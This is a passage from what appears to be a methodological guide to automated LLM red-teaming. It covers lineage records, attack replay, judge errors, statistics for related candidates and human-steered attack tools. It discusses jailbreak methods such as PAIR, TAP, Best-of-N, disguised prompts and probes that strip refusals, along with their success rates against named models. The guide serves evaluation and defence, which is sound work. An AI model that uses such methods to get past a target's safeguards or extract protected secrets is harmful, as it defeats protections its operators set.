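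Those conversations may be enough to trace a chain of prompts within one run. They help less when an employee rewrites a prompt from one run and it becomes a seed for another. Testers can record which prompt was rewritten and who rewrote it in PyRIT's free-form labels or metadata, but they have to agree on a format and remember to use it.

PyRIT also computes a hash for each configuration, a short code that changes whenever the configuration does. A second hash ignores details such as the server's address, so testers can easily find all the results from one set-up even if it ran on different servers. Both hashes depend only on the information available to PyRIT, so they stay the same if a provider quietly replaces a model but keeps its name.

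The hash also doesn't protect the record from later changes. PyRIT recalculates it whenever it loads a configuration and ignores the stored value, so an altered configuration gets a new, matching hash. PyRIT also lets testers edit stored prompts and results in place. This helps when correcting a label, but a museum that may need the record as evidence should save a read-only copy when each run ends.

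In garak, an "attempt" is one prompt and all the replies to it. The sample configuration in the documentation requests five replies per prompt. The *Reporting* page describes a file with the progress and results of the whole scan, and a separate log of successful attempts. Each attempt has a status that shows whether garak has sent the prompt and whether a detector has scored the replies, so readers can tell an unsent candidate from a failed one.

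Garak can also transform prompts before sending them, using components called buffs. Its documentation advises developers to store the original attempt's ID in the new attempt's notes but doesn't require it, so the link exists only if the buff's developer added it. Probes that hold conversations create a new attempt at every turn and can alter the conversation history, for example by removing a refusal. The attempt includes the altered history, but it includes the reason for the change only if the probe adds a note.

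Both tools were built to test a target, which may explain why they record replies and scores more fully than how each prompt was derived from earlier ones. The missing details hardly matter for a fixed set of probes, but they matter much more when a helper refines its own prompts over hundreds of attempts.

### Replaying an attack after a fix

Suppose the museum adds a filter, releases version 13 of its assistant, and sends candidate 41 again. This time the reply doesn't contain the word. One such reply is weak evidence of a fix, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. According to garak's documentation, a prompt that succeeds on one reply in five is a working jailbreak. A single replay of such a prompt would fail 80% of the time even if nothing had changed.

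If the replies are independent and the prompt succeeds on 20% of them, the museum needs 14 replays to bring the chance of missing the weakness below 5%. If the prompt succeeds on only 2%, it needs 149. The museum can't know the rate from a single success, so it should replay the prompt many times on version 12 before switching that version off. Samvelyan and colleagues allowed for variation in one of their tests by generating four replies per prompt and counting the prompt as a success if any reply was harmful. At a 20% success rate, four replies would still miss the weakness 41% of the time.

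Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's replies vary less, but it also tests a set-up that visitors don't use. It might hide a reply that appears once in fifty conversations at the normal setting.

The museum should also replay candidate 41's relatives, which are recorded in its lineage. These include candidates that failed on version 12 but might succeed on version 13. If candidate 41 now fails but a close variant works, the fix has blocked one wording without removing the weakness. PyRIT marks replies that a filter blocked, and if every replay is blocked this way, the assistant may still be writing the word before the filter catches it.

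Conversations are harder to replay because the assistant will probably answer the first message differently, so the stored second message may no longer make sense. If the programming interface allows it, the museum can insert the old replies into the history and test only the last turn. Or it can have the helper hold a new conversation with the same goal, which tests whether the weakness still exists but doesn't repeat the original attack.

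Replay becomes impossible once a provider withdraws the target model. The stored reply is then the only evidence of what the model did, and the museum can't collect more replies to estimate how often the model behaved that way. Losing the helper does less damage, because a candidate is text and can be used without the model that wrote it. But the museum can no longer run the test for parents described above, which needs the same helper to write again from the same context. If the judge disappears, the museum can score the replies with a new one, as long as it kept them and not just their scores.

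### Giving credit and assigning blame

The record lets a tester find out which change made an attack work. The score rose from 4 to 10 between candidates 17 and 41, after the helper asked for a completed example of the page and J. Moss cut a sentence. Either change may have contributed, and so may chance. The museum can test this by sending candidate 17, the draft 41a and the edited 41b to version 12 twenty times each. If version 12 reveals the word 0, 9 and 11 times respectively, the helper's new question accounts for most of the improvement, and there is little evidence that the edit helped.

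Recording where each candidate came from works best when each generation contains one change, or when the software saves the intermediate versions. In *Rainbow Teaming*, the helper rewrites each parent for a new category and then for a new style, but the target receives only the final version. Saving the text after the first rewrite would let testers send both versions and learn which rewrite changed the target's response.

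The museum can also use the record to check which model did the prohibited work. It can with some confidence blame the assistant for revealing the discount word only if the word isn't in the text the helper read, the candidate, or any earlier turn.

With harmful text, the question is often how much of it the target wrote. A helper might write most of a prohibited document in its prompt and ask the target to correct the grammar. A judge that reads only the reply would count this as a complete success, although the target contributed very little. Someone has to compare the prompt with the reply, so the record must contain both in full.

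Other models may also have written part of the exchange. Microsoft's PyRIT can start a test with a simulated conversation, and it gives the simulated replies a special role so that testers don't mistake them for the target's. PyRIT's converters can also call a language model to rewrite a prompt before it is sent. Comparing the text before and after conversion shows what the helper wrote and what the converter changed.

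### Who may hold the archive

An archive that supports replay is also a collection of working attacks, with notes on how to improve them. The museum's copy also contains the discount word, in the reply to candidate 41. PyRIT can keep its records in a file on the tester's computer or in a shared Azure SQL database. A local file is easy to copy and hard to track. A shared database lets the museum control access in one place, but more people can reach the records.

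W3C's core terms cover who was responsible for a prompt but not who may read it, so the museum has to set that rule itself. It could sensibly divide the record by role. Managers can see IDs, parents, scores and the rule each candidate tested, which is enough to follow progress. Developers also need the text of the attacks they are fixing. If an attack exploits the underlying model and not just the museum's instructions, the model's supplier needs the text too. The whole archive can stay with the few people who run the tests.

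If the museum gives an auditor hashes of the prompts at the end of testing, the auditor can later confirm that a prompt the museum discloses is the one it tested, without holding the attack in the meantime. Hashing doesn't protect short secrets such as the discount word, because anyone could hash every word in a dictionary until one matched.

To share results more widely, a tester can convert a garak scan into the open format of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), as garak's *Reporting* page describes. According to garak's *report (AVID)* page, the conversion uses information about the scanned model and the average pass rate for each probe. Other users could learn from these what kind of test a model fails without getting a prompt to copy. The software also loads the raw records during conversion, so a tester should read the converted file before publishing it.

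How long to keep the archive depends on what the replies contain. The museum can change its discount word when testing ends, which makes the old replies harmless. A developer whose target produced dangerous instructions can't make them harmless, so it may delete those replies and keep the prompts and scores. But then nobody can check the judge's decisions or score the replies again.

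## Scoring candidates and counting successes

A few runs can produce a thousand candidates and replies, too many for the museum's staff to read. A judge usually reviews them first, and people see only the replies it flags or ranks highest. The judge's mistakes therefore affect which replies people see and distort any success rate based on its verdicts.

### How judge errors shape the reading list

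A judge can flag a harmless reply as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success (a false negative). Chao and colleagues measured both kinds of error in six judges when choosing one for PAIR. Three experts labelled 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and the researchers compared each judge's labels with the experts' majority vote.

The last two columns below apply each judge's error rates to 1,000 candidates, of which 10 truly succeed.

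| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives | Flagged per 1,000 | Real successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 168 | 9 |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% | 116 | 7 |
| Rule-based classifier | 80% | 23% | 16% | 236 | 8 |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 75 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 74 | 5 |
| Small trained classifier (BERT) | 66% | 4% | 74% | 42 | 3 |

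A judge that does well on a balanced test can still produce mostly false alarms when successes are rare. Llama Guard flags 53% of the 10 real successes and 7% of the other 990 candidates, so only about 5 of its roughly 75 flags are correct. If half the candidates were real successes, as in the experts' test, the same error rates would make almost nine in ten flags correct.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they would rather understate PAIR's success rate than count harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard was also open, so others could repeat the experiments. The choice suits researchers who want to show that a method works, but a developer looking for weaknesses might prefer GPT-4. At a minute per reply, GPT-4's longer list would take an extra hour and a half to read, but it would contain four more real successes.

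All these judges are old, and their error rates are rough estimates. About 50 of the replies were harmless, so a false positive rate of 7% means only three or four mistakes.

Missed successes are hard to recover. In the Llama Guard example, about 5 remain among the 925 unflagged candidates, and someone who read 100 of those at random would most likely find none. The museum's search for the discount word rarely raises a false alarm, but it also misses successes, such as a reply that spells the word out letter by letter.

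Judges may do even worse on the replies that attacks produce. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models, and people agreed with only 1,437 of the flags, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This was a hard test, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. The result still matters for anyone who uses a judge to choose which replies to read, because the flagged replies are the ones they will see.

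False positives do more damage when the helper makes many attempts at each goal. Suppose the museum's assistant never breaks a rule, but the judge wrongly flags 7% of its replies. If the errors are independent, 50 attempts to make it break a rule have a 97% chance of producing at least one flag, and the museum would conclude that the assistant breaks nearly every rule.

Best-of-N is an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

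### Rechecking successes with a panel

Several judges can correct one another if they make different mistakes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a panel of judges to check attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Later in the same study, Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of the expense.

The tests used HackAgent, an open-source red-teaming toolkit, and covered 7,826 harmful requests. During each attack, a fast scorer rated the target's replies to guide the search. Afterwards, three judges from different companies rechecked every reply the scorer had flagged. Franco counted a success only if at least two of them agreed.

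One of the three judges confirmed 99% to 100% of the flags, so a reply needed only one vote from the other two. Franco then switched to five judges and required four votes. The table shows the confirmed success rate per attempt under both rules. The five-judge figures come from adding up the study's counts across harm categories.

| Method | Opus 4.8, two of three | Opus 4.8, four of five | Fable 5, two of three | Fable 5, four of five |
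|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11.5% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 8.0% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The two methods that adapt to the target's replies did best on both models. That may not hold for every target, since a single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1, close to TAP's 8.8%. Franco tried six disguises per request, so the share of requests on which at least one disguise worked could be up to six times the rate shown in the last row.

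The voting rule can also change which target looks weaker. Franco combined the results for TAP and the persuasive rewrites, the two methods used on all three models. If one vote out of five is enough, the attack success rate is 10.4% against Opus 4.8 and 9.9% against Fable 5.1. If four votes are required, it is 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. The rate against Fable 5 is the lowest under every rule. Testers should therefore keep each judge's vote as well as the panel's verdict.

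The five judges individually confirmed between 20% and 67% of the scorer's flags. The panel saw only the replies that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false positives but couldn't find successes that the scorer had missed.

No one has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale either. When Franco read a small sample from Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the confirmed replies began like a refusal or a warning and then gave the requested content, so a reviewer who read only the first few lines would have rejected them.

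### Why related candidates are weaker evidence

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and 80 of the museum's 200 candidates succeed, a rate of 40%. The standard error measures how much this rate would vary if the museum repeated the test. If the candidates were independent, it would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. But they aren't independent, because the helper derived all 200 from 10 seeds, and candidates from the same seed share wording and ideas.

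The standard correction is the design effect, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to red teaming:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of candidates in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. ρ is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from unrelated candidates, and 1 if all the candidates in a family always succeed or fail together. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The 200 candidates then provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, so the standard error rises to 9 points and the 95% confidence interval widens from 33–47% to about 22–58%.

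Writing more candidates from the same seeds barely increases the effective sample size. It is only 33 for 2,000 candidates from 10 seeds, compared with 154 for 200 candidates from 100 seeds.

The size of the effect varies a lot between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) looked at reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only about 10% on another, so testers should estimate ρ from their own results.

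That is difficult with only ten seeds. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that corrected standard errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 groups, so even 9 points may be an underestimate. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

Another option is to resample whole families. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests models on 20 families of scenarios. To get a confidence interval, it draws 20 families at random, allowing repeats, keeps every variant in each, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

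Attempts within a run depend on one another even more, because the helper bases each prompt on earlier replies. Kaur argues that such a run therefore counts as one trial. Suppose the museum makes ten runs of 90 attempts at one rule, and all 900 attempts fail. If the attempts were independent, the museum could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.33% of attempts succeed. Counting each run as one trial, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of runs succeed, and even this assumes that no run carries over memories from another.

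A failed run also means little if the helper couldn't have found the weakness anyway. Kaur recommends trying the method on a model known to have the problem. The museum could weaken the rule in some copies of its assistant. If the helper breaks 90% of the weak copies and 10% of the strong ones, a failed run cuts the odds that the assistant is weak to a ninth of what they were. If it breaks 85% of the strong ones instead, the odds fall by only a third. The helper's success rate against weak copies is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how informative a failed run is.

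### Splitting data by family

Developers often train a filter on some of the prompts a helper finds and test it on the rest. If the museum splits its candidates at random, candidate 17 may go into the training data and its child, candidate 41, into the test data. The filter might then catch candidate 41 only because it resembles candidate 17, and the museum would overestimate how well the filter handles new attacks. The museum can use its lineage records to keep each family together in either the training data or the test data.

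A family can also be a set of replies to the same question. The dataset in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a study of judges, contains answers from 16 models to every question, under various attacks. A judge trained on a random part of it could learn to recognise the questions instead of judging the answers, so the researchers kept all the answers to each question together when splitting the data.

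Attacks can be related in more than one way. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes detectors for attempts to make a model leak private text, a problem much like the museum's. It tests them separately on new private text, new attack templates, and both at once. A filter might pass the first test because it recognizes the templates, but still fail the second.

A stricter test leaves whole datasets out of training. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that earlier research found ordinary splits raised detectors' scores by several points compared with this method. Separate datasets can still be related. Before running such a test, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) merged two collections of attacks because both targeted a model with the same instructions to protect a password.

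If the helper often combines two parents, most of the museum's families may be linked, leaving no clean way to split them. The museum could then start new runs from new seeds and use the resulting candidates only for testing.

### Why the best candidate looks too good

Suppose the museum has 20 candidates that each work 10% of the time, and it tries each one five times. A given candidate has an 8.1% chance of succeeding in at least two of its five tries. The chance that the best of the 20 appears to work at least 40% of the time is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.081)^20, or 82%. The chance that it appears to work at least 60% of the time is about one in six.

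The remedy is to choose the candidate first, then test it again and count only the new results. If the museum sent the chosen candidate another 50 times, it would expect about five successes.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in a similar process. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for ordinary tasks such as maths problems, and the software kept a new version if it scored higher. When every choice was based on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and current versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate of the improvement was still off by about 6 points.

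Luck can also distort the search, because a candidate that scores well by chance can keep a better one out of TAP's shortlist or Rainbow Teaming's grid. Hu and Tang suspected a similar effect, in which an overrated version is harder for real improvements to replace, but they couldn't isolate it in their experiments.

Fresh trials measure how well the chosen candidate works, but not how well another search would do. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions. Its procedure fixes the shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a set of new test cases in two. It uses one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure how well the weighted shortlist performs. This accounts for the final choice but not for the different shortlist a second search might have produced.

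To account for that as well, testers have to repeat the search. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) takes the best attack from each of several PAIR searches and measures it on 60 test items not used in the searches. It then resamples both the searches and the items to estimate how much the results would vary.

New trials correct for lucky successes but not for a judge's consistent errors. If a candidate makes the assistant describe the checkout page in a way that the judge always misclassifies as a leak, the candidate will seem to succeed in every new trial. A different judge or a person should therefore check some of the new replies.

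### Measuring variety

Fifty successful prompts might expose fifty weaknesses or the same one fifty times. The common measures of variety can all miss the difference.

| Measure | What it calculates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (Self-BLEU) | How many words or phrases the prompts share | A paraphrase or added nonsense counts as variety |
| Distance in meaning | The average distance between the prompts' embeddings | A few groups of near-copies can score as well as many separate ideas |
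| Coverage | How many categories or strategies have at least one success | One success fills a category, and the score depends on how someone defined the categories |

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses word overlap as its main measure and compares single words, so reordering the same words does not raise the score. But prompts with different wording can still share an idea. For example, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of attacks that all contained the same request and differed mainly in a string of text at the end.

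Averaging the distances in meaning can also make groups of near-copies look as varied as a set of separate ideas. Suppose the museum has 20 prompts in two groups of ten near-copies, with a distance of 0 within each group and 0.8 between them. The average distance over all 190 pairs is 0.42, the same score that 20 separate ideas would get if they were each 0.42 apart. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also warns that prompts with varied embeddings may still use similar styles of attack or test the same kind of risk.

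Coverage measures those differences directly but doesn't show how evenly the successes are spread. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), the first 500 successes of one type of attack covered all 9 risk categories, all 12 strategies and more than 95 of the 108 possible combinations. Most combinations could have had several successes each, or one could have had about 400 and nearly all the others just one.

A tester's results can also depend on when they measure. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a helper three times and measured variety as the average distance between its prompts for the same goal. By the end, the helper had kept only 61% to 63% of its original variety, while its success rate had risen by 58 to 81 points. In two of the runs, however, variety first rose to 141% and 166% of its original level, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded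 that training made the prompts more varied.

Tava also counted near-duplicates, sorted successful prompts by strategy and compared prompts of similar length, since a change in length alone could affect the distances.

Rewarding variety can still help. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a reward for differing from earlier attacks slightly lowered the helper's success rate on the kinds of goals it had trained on but raised it on other kinds. With some settings, the same reward made training fail completely.

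### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing, for example by using the same number of attempts per goal, and if the measurements are accurate enough to support the conclusion.

Using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may make different mistakes on different targets. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes the judge flags and f its false positive rate, the expected measured rate is

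ta + f(1 − a)

In the researchers' example, an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. The measured success rates could still be 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, if t were 90% and f were 30% for the first, and t were 76% and f were 16% for the second. An earlier study found a real case in which judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

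If testers know t and f, they can solve the formula for a. This works poorly when successes are rare. In the Llama Guard example, the judge flags 7.5% of candidates and the formula correctly gives a true rate of 1%. If the false positive rate were 6% instead of 7%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of 3%. Checking the flagged replies by hand would be more reliable.

The test goals can also make a comparison misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that another study had used to test OpenAI's ban on political activities. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a high success rate on these requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

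Targets also differ in how often they reply. Fable 5 returned some text in 56% of Franco's attempts with TAP and the persuasive rewrites, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from returning nothing. The success rate over all attempts is still the better measure of how often an attacker gets harmful text, while the rate among replies shows more about how the model behaves when it answers.

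When the museum replaces version 12 of its assistant with version 13, it needs to compare the two. If it tests version 13 only with the candidates that did best on version 12, the success rate will probably fall even if the assistant hasn't improved, because some of those candidates did well by luck. The museum should replay the same candidates on both versions and compare the results candidate by candidate, as Miller recommends. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. But the helper developed these candidates against version 12, so the museum also needs new runs against each version, with the same helper, number of attempts and judge.

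## How people choose, edit and steer candidates

In the museum's successful run, J. Moss chose candidate 17 to develop and later cut a sentence from the helper's draft of candidate 41. These are two of the six kinds of decision a person can make during a test.

| Decision | What the person decides | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Which rules to test, and against what kind of attacker | Test the discount word against ordinary visitors |
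| Supplying seeds | Which prompts the helper starts from | Give the helper three questions from visitors' emails |
| Picking from a list | Which of the helper's candidates to send | Send two of ten |
| Editing | What to change in a candidate before sending it | Cut a sentence that no visitor would write |
| Choosing a line to develop | Which attempt the helper builds on next | Continue from candidate 17 |
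| Confirming a finding | Whether a success is real, repeatable and worth reporting | Replay candidate 41, then tell the developers |

A person can make some of these decisions and leave the rest to software. For example, in *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Wang and colleagues gave a language model human-written attack prompts and had it write similar ones.

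Labelling outputs is a separate job from choosing candidates. A labeller reads a reply and marks whether it breaks the rule, often to check or train a judge. Someone confirming a finding also labels the reply, but has to decide as well whether the result would happen again and whether anyone needs to act on it. It helps to have different people choose candidates and label outputs, since someone who has spent an hour on an attack has a reason to call it a success.

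### When the top score isn't the best choice

Suppose the museum starts a new run against version 13 of its assistant. The helper writes five candidates, and the software first tries each one ten times on a cheap open model with the same instructions. A candidate's score is the number of replies that contain the discount word.

| Candidate | Score | What J. Moss notices |
|---|---|---|
| A: asks for a completed checkout page in new words | 7 | Almost the same as candidate 41, which the developers already have |
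| B: four paragraphs of invented error messages | 6 | An ordinary visitor wouldn't write this |
| C: has lost a group booking code and asks which codes the checkout accepts | 4 | Visitors do lose codes, and no earlier candidate asked about them |
| D: asks the assistant to fill in an attached form | 5 | The museum's website doesn't accept attachments |
| E: asks politely for the staff word | 1 | Early candidates already tried this |

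Moss sends candidate C, although three others scored higher. Five criteria support the choice:

- Realism is whether the people the test is about would plausibly write the prompt. B fails this for ordinary visitors.
- Severity is how much harm a success would do. A reply to C might reveal the group and press codes as well as the staff word.
- Novelty is whether a success would expose a weakness the team doesn't know about. A would mostly confirm an old one.
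- Coverage is whether the prompt tests something that the whole set of attempts has missed. C is the first to touch the instructions about group bookings.
- Relevance is whether the prompt fits the goal and the system that visitors actually use. D depends on a feature that doesn't exist.

These criteria can conflict. If one determined visitor could post the word online, a single success would matter a lot even if the prompt looked odd, and B would be worth sending too. The museum has to resolve this conflict when it sets its goals.

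The scores are only a rough guide, since each comes from ten replies by a stand-in model. The museum could send all five for a few pence, so Moss's judgement matters more for deciding which candidate gets the next twenty attempts and which successes the developers spend a day on.

### Early studies of people and suggestions

The first experiments with this kind of teamwork used simpler targets than a chatbot. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect whether a character is injured in the next sentence of a story. They then hired contractors to rewrite violent passages until the classifier scored them as safe, even though a reader would still see the injury.

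The contractors' tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked a word, the tool listed replacements proposed by a language model, with those that lowered the score most at the top. The tool cut the average time to find one success from 20 minutes to 13, or by 35%. After the researchers had trained the classifier on earlier attacks, the tool cut the average time from 44 minutes to 26, or by 41%.

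The contractors tended to produce borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. The researchers found more blatant failures with the same tool, partly because they searched in different ways. The tool's ranking measured only how well a word lowered the score, so the person had to look for serious failures. Two other contractors labelled each resulting passage, and a third settled disagreements. Labellers disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones.

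In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), the helper suggested whole questions. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage and wrote questions about it, earning a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. They could accept, edit or reject the helper's suggestions. The researchers compared twenty set-ups and collected 2,000 checked questions from each.

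The table shows the set-ups in which the helper had learned from earlier adversarial questions and the software also suggested an answer. The times are medians.

| Order of suggestions | Time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 62 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Most probable wording first | 39 seconds | 5.6% | 16 minutes |
| Questions the model was least sure of first | 50 seconds | 7.8% | 14 minutes |
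| Questions the model answered worst first | 44 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

Workers were fastest when they saw the most natural suggestions first, and most successful when they saw the hardest first. But the order that made workers most successful didn't always produce the most useful training questions. On one difficult test set, a model trained on the natural-first questions scored 40.3 out of 100, compared with 36.2 for one trained on the hardest-first questions and 34.2 for one trained on questions written without suggestions.

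### AdaTest and AdaTest++

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool in which the person's choices steer the helper. The software takes about seven existing tests on a topic and has the helper write 25 to 150 more. It runs these on the target and ranks them by how badly the target fails. The person looks at only the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. The tests they keep become examples for the helper in the next round.

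In one session, a user tested whether a model could recognise negative reviews. The user started from "This is not good", which the model correctly gave no chance of being positive. After accepting suggestions for a few rounds, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated 94% likely to be positive.

The person also catches mistakes in the tests. One suggested test marked the model wrong for classifying "I am tired of being silenced" as negative. The sentence is negative, so the user ignored the suggestion.

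In the first of Ribeiro and Lundberg's two studies, ten people with a background in machine learning each did eight tasks of eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with the established testing tool CheckList, in random order. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, which did worse in only one of the 80 combinations of user and task.

In the second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a content filter wrongly flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with the simpler tool. This figure is less reliable because everyone used the simpler tool for five minutes and then AdaTest for ten, so practice may have contributed. To check whether the statements were realistic, other people with the relevant political views judged whether they could imagine posting them. These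 reviewers approved statements twice as often when the writer shared their views as when the writer was playing a role.

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues thought AdaTest gave people too little control after the first few examples (*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, 2023). Their version, AdaTest++, adds a box where users can ask for a particular kind of test in plain words, a tree that shows which topics they have covered, and a "Not sure" label. The researchers also watched six experts at work and turned the experts' strategies into templates that less experienced testers could fill in.

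Six industry practitioners then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each, three on a sentiment classifier and three on a question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures per minute, compared with between 0.6 and 2 in the AdaTest studies. The tasks were broader than in those studies, so the rates don't show which version is better. The helper generated 80% of the failures in the sentiment task and 64% in the question-answering task, and participants wrote the rest. At first, participants relied mostly on their own experience. For example, one wrote arithmetic questions because a child's maths book was lying nearby. Later they used the templates more, and surprising results often gave them new topics to explore.

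### PersonaTeaming

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple wanted people to steer the helper by describing who is writing the prompt. In *PersonaTeaming*, they first tested the idea without people, by adding personas to RainbowPlus, the search method that keeps many prompts in each cell of a grid.

Some versions used one fixed persona. In others, a model wrote a new persona for each prompt, scored how well the old and new personas suited the prompt, and kept the better one. The personas were either red-teaming experts, with a motive and relevant skills, or ordinary users, with details of their everyday lives. The researchers started from up to 150 harmful requests and averaged the results over six GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. Success rates are per attempt, and a higher variety score means the prompts share fewer words.

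| Method | Success | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With a historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With a political strategist (expert) | about 21% | 0.553 |
| With a stay-at-home mother (ordinary user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With a yoga instructor (ordinary user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated expert personas | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

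Only the generated expert personas clearly improved both measures. The researchers suggest that a stated motive makes prompts more successful and everyday details make them more varied. This is plausible, but four fixed personas are too few to establish it, because the two ordinary users differed from each other in variety more than either expert differed from the baseline. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and also judged the replies, so some of the improvement may come from judging errors.

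#### The study of 11 practitioners

The researchers then built an interface in which people write their own personas. The helper rewrites a starting prompt in the persona's voice, and the person can edit the result, ask for suggestions or revise the persona. Eleven professional AI testers tried it. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten minutes with a fixed menu of risks and attack styles, and thirty minutes with personas.

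All of them edited the helper's prompts further. Those who made more edits tended to have more successful attacks (r = .79, 95% CI .35 to .94), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (r = −.68, 95% CI −.91 to −.14). One participant wrote four personas, made nine further edits and had four successes, while the participant who wrote the most personas made three edits and had no successes.

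The correlations can't establish the researchers' conclusion that editing appears more productive than writing extra personas, though that conclusion may be right.

Each edit gives the person another chance to succeed. If every edited prompt had a 30% chance of working, nine edits would produce 2.7 successes on average and three would produce 0.9, even if editing never improved a prompt. Promising results could also lead to more edits, because people have good reason to keep editing a prompt that almost works and to try a new persona when one fails badly. Skill may also matter, if experienced testers edit more and choose better targets.

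The two correlations also aren't independent evidence, because everyone had about thirty minutes and time spent on personas left less for editing.

With only 11 people, the strength of the relationship is also very uncertain. A correlation of .35 would mean that the number of edits accounts for 12% of the variation in success, and one of .94 would mean 88%. The researchers reported only the quantitative relationship they considered robust, which makes an overestimate more likely, for the same reason that the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is. They present these results as hypotheses for later work.

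To test the idea directly, researchers could randomly assign testers either to edit prompts from one persona or to write several personas, and give both groups the same number of attempts. They would also need to vary the order of the sessions. Everyone in this study used the persona tool last, so its advantages over the earlier sessions could come from practice.

### Setting the goals and leaving the rest to an agent

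A person can also leave most of this work to an agent. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a system built by their security company, Dreadnode. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. It then runs the tests and writes a report. The operator can step in to ask for a different attack, for example, or a focus on partial failures.

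In the company's test, one operator gave the agent 68 goals. Help Net Security reports in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the agent carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with an 85% success rate and no human-written code. Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so this rate is weak evidence about current leading models. Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Nobody has formally compared the system with expert testers, and a full assessment would take days.

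If the 85% is a rate per attack, the operator had about 570 apparent successes to check. At a minute each, checking them would take nine and a half hours, three times as long as the attacks took. The operator's main work has therefore moved from building tests to deciding which findings are real and which matter. Help Net Security warns that teams could mistake a long, neatly labelled list of critical findings for better security.

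### How much the instructions matter

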